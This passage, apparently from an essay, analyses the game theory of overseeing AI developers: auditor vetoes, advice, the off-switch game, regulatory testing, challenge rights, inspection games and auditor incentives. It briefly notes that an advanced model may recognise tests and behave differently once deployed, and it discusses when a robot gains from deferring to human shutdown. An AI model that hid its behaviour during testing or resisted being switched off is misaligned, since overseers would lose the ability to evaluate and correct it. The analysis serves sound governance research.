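| 0.90 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |

An overconfident developer will therefore turn down auditors it needs. If it believes its model is 99% likely to be safe, it will refuse to give a veto to an auditor that errs 5% of the time. If the true probability is 60%, refusing lowers the developer's expected payoff from about 5.5 to 1.2.

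### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version of this result for a robot that a human can switch off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for an answer. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

Let U be the value of the planned action to the human, and let switching the robot off be worth 0. A rational human who knows U lets the robot go ahead only if U is positive. Waiting therefore replaces every negative value of U with 0. If the robot decides alone, it can only compare the average of U with 0. With E standing for the average over the robot's beliefs, the result is:

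E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of choosing the better option in each case, and the right side is the value of the option that is better on average. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who decides case by case could make the same choice every time. It is larger if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the developer's example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 1.2.

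However, the human has to be good at judging U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by letting the human decide, and it expects to lose if the human might choose wrongly.

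To study cases in between, the researchers assumed a human who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of having a human whose decisions depend on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the off switch went off at random. So the robot should wait if it is very uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the assumptions about the bell curve and the pattern of errors as unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of human error.

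Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a robot, or a developer, shouldn't be as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty beyond that makes the robot more likely to accept correction but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human, whereas a developer can usually run more tests of its own. If it could learn everything the auditor knows from tests that lower its payoff by 2, it would get 6 − 2 = 4 without the auditor, so the auditor's knowledge would be worth at most 2 to it.

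### Whether advice would be enough

The developer doesn't need to grant a veto to get the 6. If an auditor with the same interests told it that the model was unsafe, the developer would withhold the model to avoid losing 12, so neither side would gain from a commitment.

Suppose instead that the auditor is more cautious than the developer. The auditor can estimate the probability that the model is unsafe, and every estimate from 0 to 80% is equally likely, so the average is still 40%. The developer would like to release the model if the estimate is below 10/22, or about 45%, but the auditor's limit is lower.

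| Auditor's limit | Developer's expected payoff if the auditor has a veto | If the auditor only gives advice |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 25% | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 1.20 |

If the auditor's limit is 25%, its advice to hold the model means the risk is between 25% and 80%. The average of that range is 52.5%, so the developer follows the advice, even though it would release some of these models if it knew the exact risk. Asking the auditor for the exact figure wouldn't help, because the auditor would exaggerate any estimate between 25% and 45%.

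An auditor with a 5% risk limit objects to so many acceptable models that the developer is better off ignoring its warnings. The models it objects to have an average risk of only 42.5%. The developer can ignore an auditor that only gives advice, but not one with a veto.

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found the same pattern for advisers who lean towards approval, such as loan officers whose pay depends on completed loans. In a yes-or-no decision, asking for advice leads to the same result as handing over the decision whenever the adviser can influence the outcome at all. When the adviser is too biased to have any influence, the decision maker does better by keeping the decision. If the decision maker also has its own evidence, asking for advice is better than handing over the decision even when the bias is small.

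Advice works less well when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose a developer must decide how many weeks of extra safety work to do before releasing a model. The best delay for the developer is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 weeks, and only the auditor can work it out. The auditor always wants a delay one week longer than the developer's best. The developer's loss is the square of the difference, in weeks, between the actual delay and the developer's best delay.

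| Who decides | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|
| The developer, without advice | 8.33 |
| The developer, with the auditor's advice | 3.08 |
| The auditor | 1.00 |

In the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of this kind of advice, the adviser can only indicate which of several intervals contains the truth, as Mylovanov (2004) explains in *Veto-Based Delegation*. In the example, the most informative advice the auditor can give is "short" or "long". "Short" means that the model needs between 5 and 8 weeks, so the developer waits 6.5, and "long" means between 8 and 15, so it waits 11.5. If the developer took more precise advice at face value, the auditor would always add a week. If the developer lets the auditor decide, it waits that extra week, but the decision uses everything the auditor knows.

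*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that handing over a decision is better than asking for advice as long as the disagreement isn't too large relative to the uncertainty. In the example, the developer does better to let the auditor decide as long as the auditor wants a delay no more than about 2.9 weeks longer than the developer does. Beyond that, the developer should ignore the auditor and choose a delay of 10 weeks.

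Advice also leaves the developer's temptation as it was, so it can't replace a veto that the developer needs to win a partner's trust.

### Who makes the effort to find out

So far we have assumed that the auditor gets its information without effort. If gathering information takes effort, the auditor may not do it when the developer can overrule the auditor's decision.

Suppose an unsafe release would lower the auditor's payoff by 12, as it would the developer's, and a thorough audit would lower the auditor's payoff by 3. If the auditor has a veto, the audit prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so the auditor does the work and the developer gets 6. If the auditor can only advise, and expects the developer to disregard half its warnings, the audit prevents an expected loss of only 2.4, so the auditor skips it and the developer is back to 1.2.

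Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a theory around this effect in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each work to learn which of a company's projects are worthwhile. If the boss gives up the right to overrule the subordinate, the subordinate has more reason to investigate, but the boss loses control over which project the company chooses.

A developer faces the same trade-off. If the auditor blocks some safe models for reasons the developer doesn't share, every 10% of safe models blocked lowers the developer's payoff by 0.6. In this example, the developer still gains from the veto unless the auditor blocks more than 80% of safe models. The gain would be much smaller if the auditor were likely to do most of the work anyway.

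Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't had time to learn about a project usually approves whatever the subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has the real authority. They say this can happen when the boss has too many responsibilities or an urgent deadline. An auditor with a veto could easily end up in the boss's position. If it had only four business days, as SecureBio did with Astra, it might have to rely mainly on the developer's account of the model.

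A veto can also make that account less complete. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates may share less with a boss who has formal authority if their interests differ sharply from the boss's, because they fear how the boss will use what they say. When their interests are close, the boss's authority can encourage them to share more. A developer that expects a hostile auditor may keep sparse records, so an auditor with a veto needs a right of access.

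### When the developer knows more

Developers often know more about their models than any auditor. To see what a veto achieves then, suppose in the delay example that only the developer knows how many weeks of safety work the auditor would want if it had the same information, and that the developer always wants to release one week sooner than that. The developer proposes a delay, which the auditor approves or vetoes. If the auditor vetoes it, a fallback they agreed on beforehand applies.

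| Arrangement | Auditor's average loss | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor decides after hearing the developer's advice | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| The developer decides, and the auditor has no veto | 1.00 | 0 |
| Veto, with a fallback of 15 weeks | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Veto, with a fallback of 6 weeks | 0.87 | 0.27 |

A veto with a harsh fallback leaves the auditor worse off than no veto. If a model needs 14.5 weeks, the developer wants to propose 13.5, but the auditor would infer the true figure and veto the proposal, because the 15-week fallback is closer to what the model needs. The developer then has a reason to pretend that the model needs much less, which makes the auditor suspicious of honest proposals in the same range. In one equilibrium, shown in the third row, the developer proposes 11 weeks for every model that needs between 12 and 14, and models that need more than 14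 wait the full 15. All other models come out a week early, as they would without a veto.

The milder fallback works better because it makes the auditor's behaviour predictable. The auditor vetoes any delay shorter than 6 weeks and approves any delay of 6 weeks or more, since vetoing those would only bring the release forward. The developer therefore reveals what it knows about most models, and the auditor stops only the most hurried releases.

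Mylovanov proved a general result of this kind. When one side knows more and the two can't pay each other, the less informed side can get its best achievable outcome by holding a veto with the right fallback, whenever the informed side always leans in the same direction. The veto holder has to commit to the fallback and give up nearly all other control over the decision. In the example, that commitment benefits the auditor. It leaves the developer worse off than with no veto, but better off than with a veto whose fallback is 15 weeks. The less the two sides disagree, the closer the fallback should be to the developer's end of the range. If they differed by only half a week, the fallback would be 5.5 weeks.

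Few regulators would accept a rule under which vetoing a model brings its release forward. Their best reason for refusing is that a fallback of 6 weeks could be disastrous with a truly dangerous model. The example leaves this out, because every model in it is safe to release within 15 weeks.

Dessein found that, when the fallback is fixed, keeping a veto usually makes the less informed side worse off unless the disagreement is extreme. In Mylovanov's restatement, an auditor with a 15-week fallback would do better to give up its veto if the two sides differed by less than about 3.3 weeks. But *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a model in which the veto is the better choice at any level of disagreement, provided that it leads the informed side to drop poor projects it would otherwise have carried out and that such projects are common enough.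 Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an informed side whose preferences don't depend on the facts, such as a developer that would release its model whatever the tests showed. A veto is then the best arrangement for the other side if that side is the more averse of the two to the risks of change. So the case against a veto applies mainly to developers whose wishes already follow the evidence closely.

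### When the developer supplies the evidence

A regulator that knows less than the developer can demand tests. The developer usually pays for them, so it may stop testing too early, while the regulator may ask for too many tests because it doesn't pay.

Suppose a regulator acts for a model's users, who, like the bank in the release game, gain 6 from a safe release and lose 20 from an unsafe one. The developer gains 10 from any approval. The model has a 70% chance of being safe. The developer can run up to three tests, each of which lowers its payoff by 3, and everyone sees the results. A safe model passes every test, while an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. The regulator is willing to approve the model once the probability that it is safe reaches 20/26, or about 77%.

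| Rule | Tests the model must pass | Developer's expected payoff | Regulator's expected payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer can apply only once, and the regulator can't ask for more tests | 1 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| The regulator can always ask for another test | The developer runs none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The regulator commits to a standard in advance | 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

Under the first rule, the developer applies after one successful test, which raises the probability that the model is safe to 82%. Under the second, the regulator would always ask for all three tests. The developer expects at the start to lose 0.5 from the whole series, so it never begins, although once it had paid for the first test it would continue as long as the model kept passing. Both sides gain if the regulator can promise to approve any model that passes two tests. The promise must be binding, because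 after the second test the regulator would prefer a third.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analysed these three rules in a model where evidence arrives continuously. The firm can stop testing at any moment, and does so once the results look bad enough. A regulator that can always ask for more evidence sets a high standard, which makes firms abandon some good products too early. A regulator that can commit to a standard chooses a lower one to keep firms testing. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this commitment leaves both the regulator and the firm better off than no commitment.

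Henry and Ottaviani connect the three rules to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies could put a drug on the market when they liked and leave doctors and patients to decide whether to use it. After the toxic medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 106 people, Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies submit safety data before selling a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gradually gained the power to demand more. More reforms followed in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects. They argue that the modern FDA can be seen as committing itself to a standard before research begins.

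It is less clear whether the regulator's commitment is better than letting the developer apply once for a yes-or-no decision. If testing is free, the commitment is better overall. In the example, the regulator would require all three tests, and the payoffs would sum to 10.8, compared with 9.7 if the developer applied after one test. If the developer applied once and could divide its free testing into very small steps, it would stop as soon as the probability of safety reached 77%. Every safe model would win approval, but so would 21 of every 30 unsafe ones, and the regulator would gain nothing on average.

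Henry and Ottaviani find that when testing is costly enough, the sum of the developer's and regulator's payoffs is higher if the developer controls the process. The regulator ignores both the cost of the tests and the developer's gain from approval, so it asks for more evidence than is best for the two of them together. The same happens in the example when each test costs 3.

Henry and Ottaviani also discuss a more flexible rule, which the economist Andrew McClellan found even better for the regulator. The regulator starts with a fixed standard and lowers it in steps if disappointing results would otherwise make the firm give up. An AI regulator would find this hard to defend in public, because the models that had tested worst would face the lowest standard.

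These results hold only if an unsafe model sometimes fails the tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that an advanced model may recognise when it is being tested and behave differently once deployed.

The sums also count only the developer and the users for whom the regulator acts. In the example, 15% of all models are unsafe but still approved if the regulator requires one test, compared with 7.5% if it requires two. If an unsafe release also does other people more than 24 in harm, the two-test standard has the higher total, even though the developer has to pay for the extra test.

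## Challenge rights in place of a veto

A regulator that tests every model before approving it spends as much effort on true safety claims as on false ones. A challenge right requires a check only when an auditor disputes the developer's claim. With suitable penalties for whoever is wrong, the auditor challenges only false claims, so the developer makes only true ones, and nobody has to run the check.

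### Announce, challenge, choose

The idea comes from Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, who studied people who know the facts of their dealings but can't prove them to a court. For example, a buyer and a seller may both know what a good is worth to the buyer. They would like a contract with a higher price for a more valuable good, but the buyer would then gain by understating the value. A contract with three stages can prevent this:

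1. The buyer announces a value.
2. The seller either accepts the announcement, and the sale goes through at the matching price, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the good for slightly more than the announced value. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller pays a fine too.

Suppose the good is worth 200 and the buyer announces 100. The seller challenges and offers it for 105. The buyer has already paid the fine, so accepting leaves the buyer 95 better off than refusing, and the buyer accepts. If the good had been worth 100, the buyer would have lost 5 by accepting and would have refused. The buyer's choice shows whether the announcement was true, so the court never has to know the value. Because the seller gains by challenging a lie and loses by challenging the truth, a buyer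 who foresees this announces the true value.

The mechanism depends on the order of moves. A lying buyer might threaten to refuse any offer after a challenge, which would leave the seller with a fine. If both chose their whole plans at once, this threat could be part of a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer lies and the seller doesn't challenge. It isn't part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a selfish buyer would accept the offer once it arrived. Moore and Repullo show that if people can pay each other and large enough fines are possible, a mechanism of this kind can enforce almost any rule, provided each participant's preferences are known to at least one other person.

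An AI developer's choice could similarly reveal whether it believes its model is safe. Suppose that after a challenge the developer must either repair the model, at a cost of 5, or release it and post a bond of 30, which it forfeits if a serious accident occurs within a year. If a safe model has a 5% chance of such an accident, the bond costs its developer 1.5 on average. If an unsafe model has a 60% chance, the bond costs 18 on average, so only a developer that believes its model is unsafe will choose the repair. But serious accidents are usually much rarer. If an unsafe model had only a 1% chance of one, the bond would have to exceed 500 to make its developer choose the repair.

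### Settling the dispute with a test

A test can replace the developer's choice. Suppose the auditor knows whether the developer's safety claim is true but needs a test to prove it. The auditor loses 1 by running the test, which is right 90% of the time. If the claim fails, the developer loses 20 and the auditor gains 5. If the claim stands, the auditor loses another 5.

- By challenging a false claim, the auditor expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 3.
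- By challenging a true claim, it expects 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 − 1 = −5.

The auditor therefore challenges every false claim and no true one. In the release game, the developer would expect to lose 0.9 × 20 = 18 by releasing an unsafe model, which is more than its temptation of 4, so it holds the model. The same penalty would deter it at any temptation below 18. With a risk of 0.3, the developer's expected payoff is 7 and the bank's is 4.2, the same as under an accurate veto.

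If a regulator with a veto ran this test on every model and followed the result, it would block 10% of the safe ones and pass 10% of the unsafe ones. The developer would expect 6.42 and the bank 3.18. The challenge right does better largely because the auditor in this example already knows which models are unsafe. A veto holder that knew as much could block those models without a test. But the bank would have to trust the veto holder, which would lose nothing by blocking a model for a bad reason. Under the challenge right, an auditor that makes an unfounded accusation expects to lose 5.

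A challenge right can also save time. Suppose a full audit takes four weeks. Under a veto, ten releases would wait a total of forty weeks. If the auditor instead had one week to challenge each claim, the releases would wait ten weeks in total, plus four for each challenge.

However, like any fine, the penalty works only if the developer can pay it. If the auditor can challenge a claim only after release, the harm may happen before the challenge. For very dangerous models, the developer would have to delay release until the challenge period had ended and the auditor had settled any dispute, which comes close to a temporary veto.

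The penalty also has to be larger if the developer is unsure whether the model is safe. With an expected penalty of 18, the developer gains 10 from a safe release and loses 14 from an unsafe one, so it will release any model with less than a 42% chance of being unsafe. The bank accepts a risk of only 23%. To make the developer equally cautious, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to about 41.5.

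### When the auditor has doubts

Few auditors know for certain whether a safety claim is true. Suppose the auditor has some evidence before deciding whether to pay for the test, but this evidence is occasionally wrong. Given the payoffs above, a challenge is worthwhile only if the auditor thinks the claim is at least 62.5% likely to be false.

Complete honesty is then unstable. If developers never made false claims, an auditor with alarming evidence about a model would have to conclude that the evidence was wrong. The auditor wouldn't challenge the developer's claim, so developers could lie without consequence. In equilibrium, developers lie just often enough to make a challenge worthwhile when the evidence is alarming, and the auditor challenges just often enough to remove the gain from lying. The table shows the result when 30% of models are unsafe.

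| How often the auditor's evidence is wrong | Share of unsafe models that the developer claims are safe | How often the auditor challenges on alarming evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 43% | 25% |
| 20% | 97% | 28% |

If the evidence is wrong more than about 20% of the time, the auditor never challenges and the developer claims that every model is safe.

If the auditor's evidence is wrong 10% of the time, removing its penalty for a failed challenge cuts the share of unsafe models with false claims from 43% to about 4%. The auditor would now challenge a claim if it thought the claim was more than 12.5% likely to be false. It would still not challenge a claim it knew was true, because it would expect to lose 0.5 after paying for the test. Honest developers face no more challenges than before, since the auditor still challenges only often enough to make lying unprofitable. The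 penalty is useful mainly against an auditor that has some other reason to harass the developer, such as ties to a rival.

Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proved in 2012 that Moore and Repullo's own mechanism is more fragile than this example. Even arbitrarily small doubts about the facts can keep announcements from being close to truthful. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the mechanism in a laboratory in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), both with slight uncertainty about the good's value and with none. A substantial number of buyers lied even when both sides knew the value exactly. Many of the buyers who lied doubted that their partners would act rationally.

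### How people responded to a challenge

A related experiment suggests that these doubts can be justified. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), a seller chose how much effort to put into a good, and more effort made it more valuable to the buyer. Both knew the value, but the price could depend only on what the buyer announced. In theory, buyers would tell the truth and sellers would work hard, but the experiment found that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges.

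The researchers' *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) gives the prices and fines. Each fine was 250, and the offer after a challenge was 5 above the announced value. These are the payoffs, leaving out the seller's cost of effort, for a good worth 260:

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer announces 260, and the seller accepts | 70 | 190 |
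| The buyer announces 240, and the seller accepts | 85 | 175 |
| The buyer announces 240, the seller challenges, and the buyer takes the offer at 245 | −235 | 495 |
| The buyer announces 240, the seller challenges, and the buyer refuses the offer | −250 | −250 |

A selfish buyer would take the offer, because −235 is better than −250. But *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening 2014), an earlier account of the experiment, reported that buyers refused about 80% of such offers. A seller who challenged this lie would then lose 101 on average, instead of gaining 175 by letting it pass. The challenge would be worthwhile only if the seller thought the buyer was at least 57% likely to accept. Sellers in the main version challenged small lies only about 20% of the time.

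Random mistakes can't explain so many refusals, because buyers would then also have accepted many offers that they should have refused. Fehr and colleagues attribute the refusals to negative reciprocity, the wish to hurt someone who has been unkind. The buyer in the table gives up 15 by refusing and takes 745 from the seller, so a buyer willing to spend just over two cents to take away a dollar would refuse. A seller who expects a refusal and wants to punish the lie would have to spend about $1.27 for each dollar taken from the buyer, and few people will do that. Buyers who showed a strong inclination to retaliate in a questionnaire two weeks before the experiment were significantly more willing to tell small lies.

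With a 20% chance of a challenge, the buyer would still do better to tell the truth than a small lie. Announcing 240 instead of 260 gains the buyer 15 if the seller accepts, but leaves the buyer 320 worse off than an accepted truthful announcement if the seller challenges and the buyer refuses the offer. Lying would be the better choice only if the buyer thought the seller was at least 16% likely to challenge a truthful announcement too. Some buyers did fear that a truthful announcement would be challenged. In one variation, a few even overstated the value, apparently to avoid a challenge.

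The researchers tried smaller fines, which might have seemed less hostile. Buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies. Some expected a challenge whatever they said, so they announced the lowest possible value and then bought the good cheaply. When pairs could choose whether to use this version of the mechanism, they kept it only 36% of the time.

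In another redesign, which worked much better, the buyer and seller announce the value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine. The seller then decides whether to challenge, which is less risky because the fine is already paid. The seller also has a reason to be angry with a buyer who lied. With the fines above, a seller who expected the buyer to refuse would spend about 52 cents, instead of $1.27, for each dollar taken from the buyer. Fehr and colleagues found that this version achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. But their theory also allows both sides to announce the same lie, because agreeing spares the seller the fine, so an auditor in the seller's position might agree that an unsafe model was safe.

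These results suggest that disputes with AI developers should be settled by a test rather than by an offer that the accused can refuse. If a laboratory's test settles the dispute, the developer can't punish the auditor by rejecting the result, but it can still retaliate by ending the auditor's access or contract. A company may be less vindictive than the people in the experiment, but it has a practical reason to retaliate, since punishing one auditor may deter the next from bringing a challenge. To limit retaliation, a challenge right should come with guaranteed access for the auditor and penalties that neither side can cancel.

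### When looking is expensive

So far the auditor has had some free evidence. If it has to pay for an inspection to learn anything, the two sides play what economists call an inspection game. Suppose the developer gains 4 by secretly breaking a safety rule. An inspection costs the auditor 1 and always finds a violation if there is one. When the auditor finds a violation, it receives a reward of 5, and the developer loses its gain and pays a fine of 20. The table gives the developer's payoff first.

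| | The auditor inspects | The auditor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer breaks the rule | −20, 4 | 4, 0 |
| The developer follows the rule | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the auditor always inspected, the developer would follow the rule, so the auditor would stop inspecting and the developer would break it again. In equilibrium, each side must be unpredictable. If i is the probability of an inspection, the developer is indifferent when 4(1 − i) − 20i = 0, so i is 1/6. If v is the probability of a violation, the auditor is indifferent when 5v − 1 = 0, so v is 1/5.

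Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. A larger fine changes the developer's payoffs, so it changes how often the auditor inspects but not how often the developer breaks the rule.

| Change | Probability of inspection | Probability of violation | Probability of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/5 | 17% |
| The fine doubles to 40 | 1/11 | 1/5 | 18% |
| The inspection costs 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 8% |
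| The reward doubles to 10 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 8% |
| The auditor loses 5 if it finds nothing | 1/6 | 3/5 | 50% |

The last row points to a problem with challenge rights. Moore and Repullo's mechanism depends on punishing false accusers, but an auditor that has to spend resources to inspect needs to be free to inspect and find nothing. The penalty that keeps a well-informed auditor honest also discourages a poorly informed one from investigating. A good arrangement would therefore let the auditor inspect without a penalty and punish it only for formal accusations that turn out to be wrong.

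A larger fine does deter violations if the auditor commits to an inspection rate in advance. If it inspects slightly more than one model in six, chosen at random, the developer always follows the rule. With a fine of 40, slightly more than one in eleven is enough. But the auditor then has the same kind of problem as the developer in the release game. Once developers follow the rule, every inspection costs the auditor 1 and finds nothing, so it would like to stop. Somebody else has to pay for the inspections and make sure they happen.

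Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this game to the training of AI systems. One language model writes code and may produce a persuasive but wrong answer, and another decides whether to flag it. They reach the same general result, that heavier penalties discourage bad answers but also weaken the reason to check. They also find that systems that learn gradually don't reliably settle at the equilibrium, so they adjust both models' rewards as their behaviour changes during training. In tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. A regulator could similarly raise the reward for finding violations when inspections became rare. But a company, unlike the models in this experiment, could anticipate the adjustment and plan around it.

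### Penalties that fall on the innocent

An inspection may also wrongly find a violation. Suppose a developer that breaks the rule pays the fine F with probability k, and one that follows the rule pays it with probability h. Let G be everything the developer gains by cheating, including the cost of the safety work it skips, minus the cost of hiding the violation. It does better to follow the rule if:

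(k − h)F > G

A developer that can refuse the arrangement must also gain by joining. If membership is worth V to a developer that follows the rule, after paying for the safety work, then V must be greater than hF. The fine F must therefore be above G/(k − h) and below V/h.

Take a G of 4 and a V of 7, the value of the bank's trust in the release game:

| Chance of a fine after cheating | Chance of a fine after following the rule | Fines that work |
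|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Between 10 and 70 |
| 50% | 30% | Between 20 and about 23 |
| 50% | 35% | None |
| 80% | 35% | Between about 9 and 20 |

In the third row, a fine large enough to deter cheating would drive away honest developers. Better detection can solve this problem, as the last row shows, but a larger fine can't. Reducing mistaken fines helps even more, because it makes cheating less attractive and joining more attractive. If the law makes the arrangement compulsory, the upper limit on the fine no longer determines who joins, although a developer might still move abroad or give up the product.

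### Challenges as signals

A disagreement about safety often becomes a negotiation. An auditor may want another three months of work on a model that the developer wants to release now. If the auditor can take the dispute to a judge, each side will draw conclusions from whether the auditor does so.

Ekmekci and Zhang (2023) analyse this kind of dispute in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*. Each side privately knows whether its demand is justified, and a justified side never gives in. An unjustified side can give in, or hold out in the hope of passing for a justified one. One side can challenge the other, which must then yield or let an outsider settle the matter. An unjustified challenger can bluff at any time, while a justified one has to wait for an opportunity, perhaps because it needs time to gather evidence.

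Suppose that a challenge costs the auditor 40% of the amount in dispute, that contesting it costs the developer 30%, and that the judge always rejects an unjustified challenge. A developer whose own position is unjustified would always yield if every challenge were genuine, so the auditor would profit from bluffing, but would contest every challenge if most were bluffs. In equilibrium, 30% of challenges are bluffs, which makes such a developer indifferent between yielding and contesting. If the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer's position is justified, a developer with an unjustified position yields half the time. If the auditor puts that chance above 60%, bluffing stops because developers would yield too rarely for it to cover its cost.

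The developer also learns from the auditor's silence. If the developer thinks the auditor is 50% likely to have a good case, an auditor with a bad case challenges less than half as often as one with a good case, so each week without a challenge is evidence that the case is bad. If the developer thinks a good case is 80% likely, an auditor with a bad case challenges about 1.7 times as often as one with a good case, and silence is evidence that the case is good.

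The right to challenge can therefore weaken an auditor with a bad case, because not using the right counts against the auditor. Ekmekci and Zhang find that a party with a bad case can benefit from the right only if its initial reputation is neither very good nor very bad, and it may not benefit at all if challenging is expensive or contesting a challenge is cheap. When both sides are almost certainly unjustified, the right always hurts the side that holds it. A developer might thus prefer an auditor with a challenge right to one that can complain indefinitely without having to prove anything.

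Giving both sides easy access to a judge may prolong the dispute. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in an earlier version of *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, found that if both sides can challenge often enough, they may never build reputations, and the negotiation can last forever. Normally, though, a challenge right has most of its effect in cases that never reach a decision. In the National Hockey League, for example, clubs and players settle more than 95% of salary arbitration cases before the hearing.

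### Publication as a challenge before the public

An auditor can settle a dispute in place of a judge. In one version of Ekmekci and Zhang's model, an auditor publicly reveals which side was justified, and a side exposed as bluffing then gives in. A publication right works in much the same way. The auditor publishes a warning, customers and investors decide whether to believe it, and the developer's penalty is the business it loses.

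In the release game, suppose the auditor publishes a warning for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and the bank can still withdraw before it switches the model on. If the initial risk is 30%, it rises to 79% after a warning and falls below 5% without one. The bank accepts at most 23%, so it withdraws after a warning and goes ahead otherwise. For the bank, this is as good as a veto based on the same evidence. Publication also lets each customer apply its own standard, so a hospital could refuse a model that a game company would accept.

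Warnings have less effect if the auditor gives them too often. Suppose the risk is 10% before any warning. A warning from the auditor above raises it to 50%, and the bank withdraws. If the auditor also warned about 80% of safe models, a warning would raise the risk only to 11%, and the bank would ignore it. An auditor's need to protect its reputation for accuracy therefore discourages false warnings, partly replacing the penalty for a failed challenge. But an auditor that expects to do only one audit has little reputation to lose, and a mistaken warning could do an honest developer serious harm before anybody corrected it.

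An auditor's silence should reassure customers only if they know the auditor was free to speak. If the developer can delay a report or remove its main finding, they can't tell whether a quiet auditor found nothing or couldn't publish what it found. The developer can also retaliate more easily over a report than over a formal challenge, because it can choose another auditor next time.

Publication protects outsiders only as far as customers care about them. If an unsafe model harmed only people who had no dealings with the bank, the bank would still gain 6 from using it and might ignore even a warning it fully believed. A veto, or a challenge right with a large enough penalty, would stop that release.

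## What the auditor gains from blocking or approving

The auditors in the earlier examples mostly cared about safety and differed in how cautious they were, but real auditors also have careers and budgets to protect. Investigators will ask why an auditor approved a model that caused a disaster, but probably nobody will ever learn that a blocked model was safe, because it was never released. An auditor may therefore be much stricter than the public would like, or much more lenient if its income depends on the developer.

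### The auditor's blocking threshold

Suppose an auditor thinks that a model will cause serious harm with probability p. If it approves the model, it receives blame B if the harm occurs and credit C if it doesn't. If it blocks the model, it receives neither. It therefore blocks when:

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C)

If B is 99 and C is 1, the auditor blocks every model with more than a 1% chance of causing harm. The bank in the release game would accept a risk of up to 23%, so this auditor would block many models the bank wants, even with perfect risk estimates.

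Suppose the auditor also receives a fee F from the developer whenever it approves a model. Its threshold rises to (C + F)/(B + C). The table applies this to the release game, assuming the auditor's risk estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60%, which keeps the average at 30%. The table shows the developer's earnings before the fee. The fee isn't comparable with those earnings because the auditor's payoffs are on a separate scale.

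| Fee for approval | Auditor blocks above a risk of | Share of models approved | Bank's expected payoff from cooperating | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 10% | 17% | 0.78 | 1.62 |
| 22 | 23% | 38% | 1.15 | 3.57 |
| 49 | 50% | 83% | −0.42 | 0, because the bank refuses |

A moderate fee helps both sides here because it offsets the auditor's fear of blame. With a fee of 22, the auditor wants almost exactly what the bank wants. But once the bank has committed, the developer would like to raise the fee to 99, which would lead the auditor to approve everything. A bank that foresees this will refuse to cooperate. The developer therefore has to give up control over the auditor's pay for the same reason it gives up control over the release.

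A fee that the auditor receives whatever it decides doesn't change the threshold, but the auditor may expect approval to bring it more work. If the auditor values the next contract at 30, and blocking a model lowers its chance of getting that contract from 90% to 60%, blocking costs it an expected 9, which has the same effect as an approval fee of 9. A job offer or continued access to unreleased models can work the same way. A government regulator that takes no fees may still have staff who hope to work in the industry, or a minister who wants the model released.

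Blame restrains auditors only if investigators trace missed hazards back to them. If investigators trace just one in ten, the expected blame falls from 99 to 9.9. The auditor would then block models above a risk of about 9% if it received no fee, but only those above 92% if it received a fee of 9.

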